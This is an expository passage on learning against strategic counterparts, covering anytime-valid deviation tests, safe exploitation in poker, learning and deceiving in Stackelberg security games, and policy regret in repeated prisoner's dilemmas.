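### Testing after every move

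A 1% false-alarm rate applies to a single check, so an agent that checks after every move has a higher overall risk of rejecting a true model. If 100 checks were independent, at least one would reject a true model 63% of the time. Checks on a growing record share most of their data, so the risk rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) likens repeated checking to p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until it gives a significant result.

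This objection holds despite Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's accuracy figures. An algorithm that is right on 99% of 10,000 steps can still reject a true model on 100 of them. Waiting for repeated rejections helps, but it doesn't set a definite limit on the chance of a false alarm.

*Anytime-valid* tests do provide one, however often the agent checks the result. Suppose the agent wants to test type A, which cooperates with probability 0.8, against the alternative that the probability is 0.5. It starts with the number 1. After each of the counterpart's actions, it multiplies the number by the action's probability under the alternative and divides it by the action's probability under A. Each cooperation multiplies the number by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each failure to cooperate multiplies it by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

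If A is true, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5, which is exactly 1. The number therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. By Ville's inequality (1939), such a gambler has at most a 1 in b chance of ever reaching b dollars. An agent that rejects A only when the number reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting A, even if play never ends. For n counterparts and a total false-alarm rate of α, Gauthier and colleagues set the threshold at n/α, so monitoring ten counterparts at 1% requires a threshold of 1,000.

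They also prove an upper limit on the average detection time. If the alternative is true, the logarithm of the number rises by an average of about 0.223 a step in this example, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The number then takes at most about 25 observations on average to reach 100, and at most about 35 to reach 1,000. Watching ten counterparts instead of one raises the threshold from 100 to 1,000 but adds only about 10 observations to the limit, because the limit grows with the threshold's logarithm.

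The number is the likelihood ratio that the posterior already uses to compare B with A. Ville's inequality adds a guarantee about false alarms, but the test still depends on the alternative. If the counterpart cooperates 95% of the time, type A is wrong, but the alternative of 0.5 is worse, so the number shrinks towards zero and the agent will probably never reject A.

The remedy is to run the calculation for many alternatives and average the results, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee. Gauthier and colleagues tried this in a predator-prey simulation where the monitor didn't know how far a predator had departed from its expected random walk. Detection time still grew roughly with the inverse square of the deviation, so a deviation half as large took about four times as long to detect. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test doesn't need a list of alternatives, which is an advantage when the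 agent has little idea how its model might be wrong.

Both tests check whether the model is exactly right, which few models of a real counterpart will be. Given enough data, a sensitive test will reject even a model whose errors don't matter. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) instead tests whether a player's belief is within a chosen distance of the others' actual strategies. Each test uses enough observations to keep both false alarms and missed errors below a chosen rate.

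A test can also fail to reject a model that is wrong. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, applied a fixed-sample test to 500 people who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The test checks the frequencies of the moves and whether successive moves are independent. It didn't reject uniform random play for 305 people (61%), and Ganzfried concludes that they were following that strategy. Fifty rounds per person are too few to support this conclusion, because a player who chose rock 45% of the time and split the rest equally between paper and scissors would usually pass.

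### When the counterpart changes

A counterpart may also change its behaviour after the agent has collected a long record. Suppose it cooperated with probability 0.8 for 500 steps and then switched to 0.2. The average cooperation rate over the whole record takes another 500 steps to fall to 0.5, since the record then has equal amounts of old and new behaviour. An average over the last 50 steps reaches 0.5 after 25.

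The shorter record makes the estimate noisier. While the true rate is 0.8, the standard deviation of a 50-step average is about 0.057, compared with 0.018 for 500 steps. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 is less than two standard deviations of the 50-step average, so the agent would have trouble distinguishing it from chance. Doubling the window to 100 steps reduces the noise by only 29% and lengthens the response to the larger switch from 25 steps to 50. Further play doesn't reduce the noise, because the agent keeps discarding old observations.

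The anytime test has a similar problem with old data. After 500 steps in which type A is true, the agent's number is extremely small. If the counterpart then starts cooperating with probability 0.2, the agent needs about 158 more steps on average to reach the threshold of 100. A test started at the moment of the switch would need about eight steps.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off in repeated games. The players agree on the probabilities of their moves, but can see only the moves. They test whether the others are keeping to the agreement, and switch permanently to punishment if a test detects a deviation. With an anytime test, the chance of ever punishing an innocent player stays below a chosen limit. However, the players are guaranteed to detect a cheat only if it deviates in the same way throughout.

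In the second version, the players divide the game into batches and test each one separately. This lets them handle deviations that change over time, but they lose the overall limit on false punishment. The batches use separate data, so the earlier figure for independent checks applies, and a 1% false-alarm rate per batch gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 batches. Raising the threshold for each new batch could restore an overall limit, but the players would then need more evidence to detect later deviations. False alarms are particularly harmful here because the punishment never ends. An agent that responds to an alarm by offering $65 for a few days can tolerate more false alarms.

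### How much to risk on an estimate

No test detects every error or change promptly, so the agent also needs to limit how much it can lose from one it misses. Suppose an agent is playing rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. It estimates that its opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. The best response to that estimate is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points a round. But if the opponent switches to playing only scissors, the agent will lose every round it plays paper. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does.

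A simple compromise is to play paper with probability w and otherwise choose uniformly among the three moves. On average, the agent then gains 0.25w per round if its estimate is right and loses w per round in the worst case. With w at one third, the gain is about 0.083 and the worst-case loss is about 0.333.

The agent can do better by playing rock one third of the time, paper two thirds, and scissors never. Scissors is a poor move against an opponent that favours rock, and playing some rock limits the loss if the opponent switches to scissors.

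| Policy | Average if the estimate is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| All three moves equally | 0 | 0 |
| One third "always paper", two thirds uniform | 0.083 | −0.333 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.250 | −1 |

*Restricted Nash response*, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in 2007, finds such policies automatically. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it, the agent assumes that its opponent follows the estimated strategy with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can, knowing what the agent believes. The agent then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) interprets p as the agent's confidence in its model. For any p, the solution is the best possible trade-off between what the agent can win from the modelled opponent and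 what it can lose to a different one.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is to play uniformly if p is below 2/3, use the mixture of rock and paper if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always play paper if p is above 8/9. An agent that is 80% sure of its estimate should therefore use the mixture. If it always played paper and met the worst possible opponent in the 20% of cases where its estimate was wrong, it would only break even on average.

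Ganzfried and Sandholm's work on safe opponent exploitation addresses a slightly different problem, how much a player can risk over a whole match. The amount depends on the match so far. If the opponent's mistakes have already given the player 3 chips more in expectation than the equilibrium guarantees, the player can risk those 3 chips and still expect to do at least as well as the guarantee overall. This is possible in poker because an opponent can give money away, for example by folding a hand that can't lose. It isn't possible in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses uniformly at random expects to earn 0 no matter what the opponent does.

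### Restricted responses in poker

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game small enough to analyse completely. With an exact model of one opponent that called too often, a restricted response at p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its worst-case loss. Against an opponent with only mild weaknesses, there was almost nothing to gain at low risk. For games too large to solve in full, *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) presents an approximate method that can achieve over half the possible gain with almost no worst-case loss.

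Those figures apply to an agent that already has a model. Li and Huang's method builds one during play. It groups similar decisions, such as those with the same private card and no raise to answer, and tracks how often the opponent takes each action in each group. For each frequency, it calculates a confidence interval that remains valid however often the agent checks it. It counts a habit as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. Even then, the model uses the end of the interval nearest the equilibrium, which is the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence.

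The agent next computes a restricted response to the model. Before playing this response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it. If that amount is more than a fixed budget, here 0.15 chips a hand, the agent discards the response and tries a lower p. This calculation doesn't use the model, so a bad model can cause the agent to miss opportunities but can't push its expected loss above the budget (apart from a small numerical error).

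Li and Huang tested several methods against 24 artificial opponents in matches of 800 hands, repeating each pairing ten times. The gains below are measured relative to an equilibrium baseline and averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain per hand (chips) | Largest worst-case loss of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
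| Full best response after a confirmed profit | 0.034 | not calculated |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The half-and-half mixture, the poker equivalent of mixing "always paper" with uniform play in rock-paper-scissors, earned slightly more than Li and Huang's method but exposed the player to a loss nearly 14 times the budget. The method that waited for a confirmed profit used a tenth of its hands to test suspected weaknesses. It lost money overall against three opponents because those tests never showed whether exploiting the weaknesses was profitable.

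The agent lost little to opponents that changed during the match. When it began exploiting one opponent's obvious weakness, that opponent switched to the best possible reply. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without the budget. Another opponent played the equilibrium for 400 hands before developing a large weakness. The agent was slow to notice, as expected of a method that pools old and new observations. It kept playing the equilibrium, which missed an opportunity but created no risk.

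Because of this caution, the agent often doesn't exploit its opponent at all. Half the opponents had small weaknesses spread over many decisions. Of these 12 opponents, the agent began exploiting only one within 800 hands, five when the match lasted 2,400 hands, and seven at 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, Li and Huang created three opponents that each made a blunder worth at least 1.30 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter. The agent earned nothing extra from them in 800 hands because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

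The safety check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, while computing a restricted response takes several seconds. But the check requires a complete description of the game and a search through all of it. An agent haggling in ordinary language has no such description, so it can't calculate its worst case this way.

### Playing without an estimate

In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent doesn't need a model of its opponent, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. The agent doesn't need to observe the opponent and raises no false alarms, and an opponent can't manipulate it by pretending to have a weakness. Li and Huang note that the poker programs that reached superhuman level over the past decade relied on this guarantee.

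An agent with full knowledge of the 24 Leduc opponents would have gained 1.169 chips a hand. An agent that had to learn about them during play and stay within its risk budget gained only 0.209, about 18% of that. In the larger Leduc game, where every opponent's weaknesses were small and scattered, the learning agent gained 0.008. So in a short match against an unfamiliar opponent, an agent can realistically lose quite little by not modelling that opponent.

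The argument for equilibrium play is weaker when opponents are unlikely to punish mistakes. Nashed and Zilberstein cite evidence that people playing rock-paper-scissors use strategies that are exploitable, but in ways their opponents can't recognise. An agent facing such players can reasonably take more risk than it would if it planned for the worst case. Computing an equilibrium can also be impractical. In robot soccer, for example, the payoffs of most actions are unknown, and even approximate solutions often require too much computation.

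Outside zero-sum games, playing one's part of an equilibrium guarantees much less. If two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but a driver who picks one without predicting the other's choice may crash. Albrecht and colleagues point out that an equilibrium prescribes behaviour for every player, while the agent controls only its own. A maximin policy still guarantees a minimum, but it may be far below what the agent could earn with a cooperative counterpart. In the shared-job example, the maximin policy is to work alone every day for 6, even if the counterpart is type A and the joint job would be worth 8.

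## Learning an attacker's choices by trying patrols

A defender with one guard and two equally important targets can hold the success rate of attacks to 50% by dividing the guard's time equally. This is a maximin policy, so the defender doesn't need to know anything about the attacker. To do better, the defender has to know which target the attacker would choose under each possible patrol, which it can learn by trying different patrols and seeing which target is attacked.

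Researchers model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it before responding. In the security version, the defender leads by committing to a random patrol, and the attacker follows by picking a target. The attacker knows from surveillance how often the guard is at each target, but not where the guard will be on the day of the attack. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) lists airport security in Los Angeles and wildlife patrols among the applications.

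### Two targets and one guard

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) give a small example in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. The attacker gains 3 if an attack on target 1 succeeds and 1 if an attack on target 2 succeeds. An attack on a guarded target fails and gains nothing. The defender loses 1 whenever an attack succeeds. If the guard is at target 1 with probability c and otherwise at target 2, the attacker gains 3(1 − c) on average by attacking target 1 and c by attacking target 2. These averages are equal when c is 75%.

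| Guard's time at target 1 | Attacker's payoff at target 1 | Attacker's payoff at target 2 | Choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | target 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 | target 1 | 30% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | either | 25% or 75% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | target 2 | 80% |

The defender should therefore go as close to 75% as it can without making the attacker switch. Going slightly over triples the attacker's success rate. Most papers assume that an indifferent attacker makes the choice the defender prefers, and a defender who doubts this can stop at 74.9%.

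The defender doesn't know the values 3 and 1, so it can't calculate the switching point, but it can find that point by bisection. It first tries 50% and sees an attack on target 1, so the switching point is no lower than 50%. It then tries 75%, the midpoint of the remaining interval, and continues in the same way. Each attack halves the interval, so after ten attacks it is 1/1024 wide, or just under 0.001.

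Estimating a probability to within 0.1 by counting took 185 observations. Bisection needs far fewer because it assumes that the attacker always takes the better target. If the attacker chooses target 1 under one patrol, it would also choose target 1 under every patrol that guards that target less. If the defender also knows that both values are whole numbers no greater than 10, ten attacks give the switching point exactly, because it must be a fraction with a denominator of at most 20, and two different fractions of that kind are at least 1/380 apart.

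The defender learns only the ratio of the two values from the search, since an attacker with values of 6 and 2 would also switch at 75%. But the ratio is enough to predict the attacker's response to any patrol, including ones the defender has never tried.

However, each observation is a real attack. In this search, the second trial is at 75%, where the attacker is indifferent between the targets. If the attacker picks target 1, the remaining eight trials all exceed 75%, and about seven of the ten attacks succeed on average, compared with five under an equal split. The defender makes up for the two extra losses over the next eight attacks, because each now succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. If the attacker picks the other target, the search approaches 75% from below and only about 3.5 attacks succeed on average.

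### Best-response regions

With three targets, a patrol consists of three probabilities, c₁, c₂ and c₃, which add up to 1. The possible patrols form a triangle, and each corner is a patrol that keeps the guard at one target all the time. Suppose the attacker values the targets at 3, 2 and 2. It prefers target 1 to target 2 when 3(1 − c₁) is greater than 2(1 − c₂), and the boundary is a straight line. Three such lines divide the triangle into *best-response regions*, one for each target. The regions meet at the patrol that spends half its time at target 1 and a quarter at each of the others.

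Within a region the attacker's choice stays the same, so the defender's payoff changes at a constant rate in any direction and is highest at a corner. The defender therefore only has to compare corners. In this example, the best corner is the point where all three regions meet. There the attacker, breaking the tie in the defender's favour, chooses target 1 and succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 67% if the guard divides its time equally. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) uses the same shortcut when the intensity of attacks changes, and proves that it does not reduce the defender's payoff if ties are broken in the defender's favour.

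Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, present an algorithm called Learn-Optimal-Commitment that finds the regions from the follower's choices alone. On the triangle, it works like this:

1. It tries a random patrol from the part of the triangle that no finished region covers. Suppose this is the equal split, which draws an attack on target 1.
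2. It provisionally assumes that the region for target 1 is the whole triangle.
3. It tests each corner of the assumed region. When the guard is always at target 2 or always at target 3, the attacker chooses target 1, as expected. When the guard is always at target 1, the attacker goes elsewhere, so the assumed region is too large.
4. It looks for the missing boundary by bisecting between a patrol that draws an attack on target 1 and one that doesn't. This gives one point on the boundary. It then bisects between pairs of patrols on either side of that point until it has enough points to fix the whole boundary, which for a line means two.
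5. It cuts off everything beyond the boundary and tests the corners of the remaining shape. When all of them pass, the region is finished.
6. It returns to step 1 until the finished regions cover the triangle, then chooses the corner with the highest payoff for the defender.

In this example, the boundary between targets 1 and 2 leaves a shape with four corners. At one corner, the guard spends 60% of its time at target 1, 40% at target 2 and none at target 3, so the attacker chooses target 3. The algorithm then makes a second cut, and all five corners of the resulting shape pass.

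At a true corner the attacker is indifferent and might choose a different target, which would make a correct corner look wrong. The algorithm therefore tests a patrol very slightly inside each corner. It can calculate how close to the corner the patrol must be because it assumes a limit on the number of binary digits in the payoffs.

### What the search costs

Suppose the leader has m actions, the follower has n, and each payoff takes at most L bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − ζ, Learn-Optimal-Commitment finds an optimal policy after a number of observations of order

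n² × (m⁷ · L · log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m)),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. C(m + n, m), the number of ways to choose m things from m + n, limits how many corners a region can have. It is 20 when m and n are both 3, about 177,000 when m is 3 and n is 100, and about 138 billion when both are 20. The cost is therefore manageable if either side has few actions. Peng and colleagues proved in 2019 that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth when both numbers increase. The formula is a poor guide to the cost of a small game, since m⁷ is already 2,187 for three actions.

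Letchford and colleagues published the first algorithm for this problem in 2009, but in the worst case the number of patrols it must try grows exponentially with m and L. Peng and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on L by assuming that every region that exists has a minimum size, that the follower breaks ties however the algorithm needs, that no two boundaries coincide, and that no more than m boundaries meet at a point. Bacchiocchi and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need any of these assumptions.

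The earlier analysis also has a problem with numerical precision. It lets the algorithm draw random policies with unlimited digits, and such a policy can fall so close to a boundary that bisection takes exponentially many steps to separate the two. Learn-Optimal-Commitment fixes this by drawing policies from a finite grid. A grid point may lie exactly on a boundary, which can stop the algorithm from finishing. A finer grid makes this less likely but lengthens the bisection, which is why the bound contains ζ.

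### An attacker that gives false answers

These algorithms assume that the attacker always picks the target with the highest expected value under the current patrol. In the two-target game, the attacker can do better by picking differently while the defender is learning. Suppose it acts as if both targets were worth 1. It then switches targets when each is patrolled 50% of the time, so the defender settles on an equal split. The attacker then goes for target 1 and gains 1.5 on average instead of 0.75, while the defender's loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

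The attacker gives up some payoff during the search. When the guard is at target 1 60% of the time, for example, it has to attack target 2 for 0.6 instead of target 1 for 1.2. Gan and colleagues leave out this loss because they expect the defender to use the learned patrol for a long time. The statistical tests that compare a model with the counterpart's actions can't detect the deception, because an honest attacker that valued both targets equally would produce the same record.

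*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gave this behaviour its name. Gan and colleagues prove that in a security game, one of the attacker's best lies always leads the defender to its maximin patrol, which the defender could have calculated without observing any attacks.

The defender can respond by deviating from the strategy it has learned is best. Suppose it learns that an equal split is best but guards target 2 only 49% of the time, leaving the guard idle for the other 1%. An attacker with equal values would then choose target 2, so the impostor has to do the same to keep up the pretence. It earns 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. If the defender has a finite list of possible attackers, Gan and colleagues can efficiently compute the policy that, in the worst case, preserves the largest share of the payoff the defender would get against an honest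 attacker. Under that policy, no attacker on the list gains by lying.

In the simulations, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff only slightly when the possible attackers were random. It reduced the payoff much more when one of them had interests exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other attacker then had an incentive to imitate that one.

The attacker in the example knows what the defender wants to protect. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) proves that a follower can find its best lie without this knowledge. The follower pretends to have various payoffs and observes which policy the leader adopts each time. If it pretends that one action is always best for it, for example, the leader's policy shows what the leader would most like to do against that action. The number of trials needed grows only polynomially with the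 size of the game. The proof assumes that the leader treats each trial as a meeting with a new follower, which is plausible on a website where anyone can open several accounts. It also assumes that the follower can check any particular outcome, even when the leader has several equally good policies.

Lying can be very profitable outside security games too. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower who knows both sides' payoffs can, by lying, bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff.

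A follower has less reason to lie when it cares less about the future than the leader does. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) uses this difference in patience to get nearly truthful answers. The search must then tolerate small errors, so each region must have a minimum width. This requirement is similar to one of the assumptions that Bacchiocchi and colleagues removed.

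### A follower that knows more than the leader

A leader can learn extremely slowly even when the follower is honest and has the same goals. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which both players receive the same reward but only the follower knows how actions produce it. The follower sees the leader's action and always plays the best response.

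In one game, the leader has to find an unknown direction θ. After it picks a direction a, the follower can accept it, for a reward of θ·a (higher the closer a is to θ), or replace it with a fallback worth slightly less than the maximum reward. The follower uses the fallback unless a is close to θ. The leader therefore sees the same response and reward for almost every direction it tries, and can't tell which ones are closer to θ. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively. Other drivers always brake, so the car never learns that this is dangerous.

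In a game with d dimensions, reducing the average loss to ε takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−2)/2) rounds. For an average loss of 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds with ten dimensions and a billion with twenty, up to a constant factor.

In another game the reward is θ·(a + b), where b is the follower's action. The follower's best response is always θ, so the leader can copy it after a single accurate observation. The follower knows θ in both games, but its response reveals θ only in the second. The patrol problem is easier in one respect, because the defender already knows its own payoffs and has to learn only the attacker's choices.

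### Several followers with private information

A defender may face many attackers with different preferences. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers a leader and n followers, each of which has one of K types in every round. The leader knows each type's payoffs but not how common the types are.

For a fixed number of leader actions, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of followers. Suppose there are ten followers, each with two types and two actions, and the leader also has two actions, so its policy is a single probability between 0 and 1. Each follower has at most one switching point per type, so there are at most 20 switching points and 21 regions, even though there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign an action to every follower and type.

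If the leader sees the followers' types after each round, its total loss compared with the best fixed policy grows roughly as √T over T rounds and hardly depends on the number of followers. If it sees only their actions, the loss still grows roughly as √T but can be much larger. One of the algorithms treats each region as a separate option with an uncertain payoff and repeatedly chooses the one that could plausibly be best. It therefore tries regions it knows little about and abandons those whose payoffs turn out to be low.

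This works because the leader can calculate the regions from the known payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs. Even with a single follower, whose type changes from round to round, a leader who sees only the follower's actions has a worst-case loss at least on the order of 2^(2L), where L is again the number of bits in the payoffs. For 32-bit payoffs, 2^(2L) is about 18 billion billion.

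Bisection fails here because one type's change of action can offset another's, leaving the frequencies the leader sees unchanged. Suppose two types are equally common and the leader's policy is a single probability. Both types choose Z when that probability is inside a narrow band, and only Z benefits the leader. Below the band, the first type chooses X and the second chooses Y, and above it they swap. The leader sees X half the time and Y half the time on either side, so it can't tell which way the band lies and has to search the whole range.

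If the leader also sees the types, it can bisect for each type separately. Bollini and colleagues use this to bring the loss back to roughly √T. Their algorithm first learns the regions of common types, discards policies that are clearly worse, and moves on to rarer types as its accuracy improves. For a defender, identifying who carried out an attack can therefore matter as much as recording the target.

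### Noisy choices

People don't always choose the option that has the highest payoff. *Quantal response*, a standard model of this behaviour, makes the probability of each choice proportional to exp(λ × payoff). When λ is zero, choices are uniformly random, and as λ grows, they approach the best response (*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, 2025).

If the attacker in the two-target game has a λ of 5, it chooses target 1 only about 55% of the time when the guard spends 74% of its time there. A single attack then gives almost no information about which side of the switching point the patrol is on, and one misleading result makes bisection permanently discard the correct half. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 attacks are enough to distinguish 55% from 50% with 95% confidence.

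The best patrol changes too. At the switching point of 75%, a noisy attacker picks each target half the time, so attacks succeed half the time on average. A defender that finds this point exactly and plays it therefore does no better than with an equal split. With a λ of 5, the defender does best at about 66%, where about 39% of attacks succeed.

But *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) points out that noise can also be informative. The frequencies of a noisy attacker's choices show how strongly it prefers one target to the other, while a perfectly rational attacker's choices show only which one it prefers. If λ is 1, the attacker chooses target 1 about 73% of the time under an equal split and 50% of the time when c is 75%. A defender that knows λ can use these two frequencies to work out that the values are 3 and 1, rather than just their ratio. If it doesn't know λ, it can't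 distinguish this attacker from one with twice the values and half the sensitivity.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues train a leader to face followers that are still learning how to respond. They train it against a simulation of the followers' whole learning process, without assuming that the followers ever reach a best response. In a simulated online marketplace where sellers' pricing algorithms adapted to the platform's display rules, the trained rules gave consumers 8.4% more surplus than the best fixed price cap did. The method needs a realistic model of how the followers learn, whereas a defender using bisection only needs to observe the attacks.

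## Repeated games with a counterpart that remembers

The attacker in the patrol game responds only to the current patrol. Other counterparts also respond to what an agent did earlier, so a move that scores well in one round can lower the agent's scores in many later rounds. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate in a round, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

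Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against *tit-for-tat*, a policy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 300. An agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104.

External regret gives the opposite ranking because it holds the counterpart's moves fixed. The cooperator faced 100 cooperative moves. Defecting against those moves would have earned 500, so its external regret is 200. The defector faced one cooperative move and 99 defections. Cooperating against those moves would have earned 3, so its external regret is zero. An agent that uses fictitious play defects here, since defecting earns more whatever the agent expects the counterpart to do.

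Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that if both players keep their external regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players would earn three times as much, but their external regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Policy regret

*Policy regret* is how many more points the agent would have earned by following the best fixed policy from the start, with the counterpart reacting to that policy. If the only alternatives are always cooperating and always defecting, the cooperator's policy regret is 0 and the defector's is 300 − 104 = 196. Over T rounds the defector's regret is 2T − 4, so its average regret approaches 2 points a round as the game gets longer.

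For the formal definition, let π₁, …, π_T be the policies the agent used in T episodes of play. Let f_t be the function that gives the counterpart's policy in episode t, and let V(π, μ) be the agent's expected reward in an episode when it follows π and the counterpart follows μ. Then

policy regret = max over π of Σ [ V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π₁, …, π_t)) ],

where the sum runs over all T episodes. External regret has the same formula, except that f_t(π₁, …, π_t) also replaces f_t(π, …, π) in the first term.

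The result depends on which alternative policies the maximum covers. An agent that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last earns 302 against tit-for-tat, because the game ends before the counterpart can retaliate. If the comparison includes that policy, the cooperator has a policy regret of 2. This regret doesn't grow with the length of the game, so the average regret per round still goes to zero as the game gets longer.

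### How hard different counterparts are to learn

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies how policy regret grows against different kinds of counterpart. The games are played in episodes of H steps. At every step, both players see the current state and act, and the state may then change. The counterpart's policy depends on the learner's policies in the current and earlier episodes.

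In the prisoner's dilemma, each round is a one-step episode. A counterpart's memory, m, is measured in episodes and includes the current one. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's move from the previous round, so it has m = 2. If m = 1, the counterpart reacts only to the current policy, as the attacker does in the patrol game.

| Counterpart | Policy regret after T episodes | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
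| Unlimited memory | at least of order T | The average loss may never shrink |
| Limited memory, changing response rule | at least of order √(T × (SA/L)^L) | Learning can take exponentially many episodes |
| Limited memory, fixed response rule | at least of order T or the number of learner policies, whichever is smaller | The learner may have to try every policy |
| Limited memory, fixed rule, similar responses to similar policies | at most of order √T, for a given game | The average loss shrinks to zero |

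The first three rows describe worst cases, but some counterparts of each kind are easy to learn. Tit-for-tat is one of them. An agent can cooperate twice, defect twice, and compare only the second round of each pair, when the counterpart is already responding to the move being tested. The payoffs in those rounds are 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent cooperates from then on. Its first cooperative move after defecting earns 0, and it finishes with 297, which is 3 less than a player that always cooperates.

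The same test is disastrous against a counterpart that defects forever once the agent has defected. The agent has 12 points after four rounds and can earn at most 1 in each of the remaining 96, so it ends with no more than 108.

### A counterpart that never forgets the first episode

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's proof for unlimited memory relies on the learner having to choose its first policy before it knows anything about the counterpart. Let π¹ be the policy it is most likely to choose first, and p the probability that it does. They construct a counterpart that always responds badly if the learner starts with π¹ and always responds well if it starts with anything else. With probability p, the learner therefore loses a fixed amount in every episode compared with starting with a different policy. It can't recover by learning, because the counterpart ignores everything after the first episode.

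Suppose an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma is more likely to open by cooperating than by defecting. Its counterpart defects in every later round if the agent opens by cooperating, and cooperates in every later round if the agent opens by defecting. After opening with cooperation, the agent can earn at most 1 in each later round, while an agent that always defected would earn 5. Cooperation is the more likely of the two opening moves, so the agent ends up with the lower payoffs with probability at least one half.

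A counterpart tailored to the agent's habits is contrived, but a counterpart could plausibly punish a past action forever. Capitaine and colleagues, for instance, use permanent punishment to enforce agreements.

A limit on memory may also restrict a counterpart less than it seems to. A counterpart that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round needs to remember only one round, but after a single defection it defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that players who pass information forward through their own actions in this way can make low regret impossible, even with one-round memory. Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid the problem by counting only the learner's policies as memory, so this counterpart has unlimited memory under their definition.

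Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues instead require the influence of older rounds to fade exponentially. One of their algorithms, which evaluates a change in one round at a time, needs this influence to be very weak. With two players, a counterpart that cooperates 50% of the time after one history must cooperate between about 44% and 56% of the time after any other history. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet this condition, because its cooperation rate switches between 100% and 0% depending on the other player's last move.

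Another of their algorithms can handle a tit-for-tat player that makes occasional random mistakes. It requires the players' strategies to change slowly and every action to keep some minimum probability. The number of rounds grows with the inverse fourth power of the average regret, so halving the regret takes at least 16 times as many rounds.

### Changing rules and secret policies

A counterpart that changes its policy can be hard to learn even if it ignores the learner. In Nguyen-Tang and Arora's example, the counterpart switches among L policies between episodes without revealing which one it is using. The learner has A actions, and the game has S(A + 1) states, where S sets the game's size. The number of episodes the learner needs depends on (SA/L)^L. If A is 2 and both S and L are 20, the game has 60 states and (SA/L)^L is 2²⁰, or about a million. The learner then needs about 100 million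 episodes, up to a constant factor, to bring its average loss down to 0.1.

A counterpart with a fixed rule can be just as hard if the learner has many policies. Suppose there are 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps. A deterministic policy picks an action for each of the 50 combinations of state and step, so there are 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The counterpart could reward just one of them and respond identically to all the others, so each failed attempt would rule out only the policy tried. A learner that tried a million policies a second would need about 36 years to try them all.

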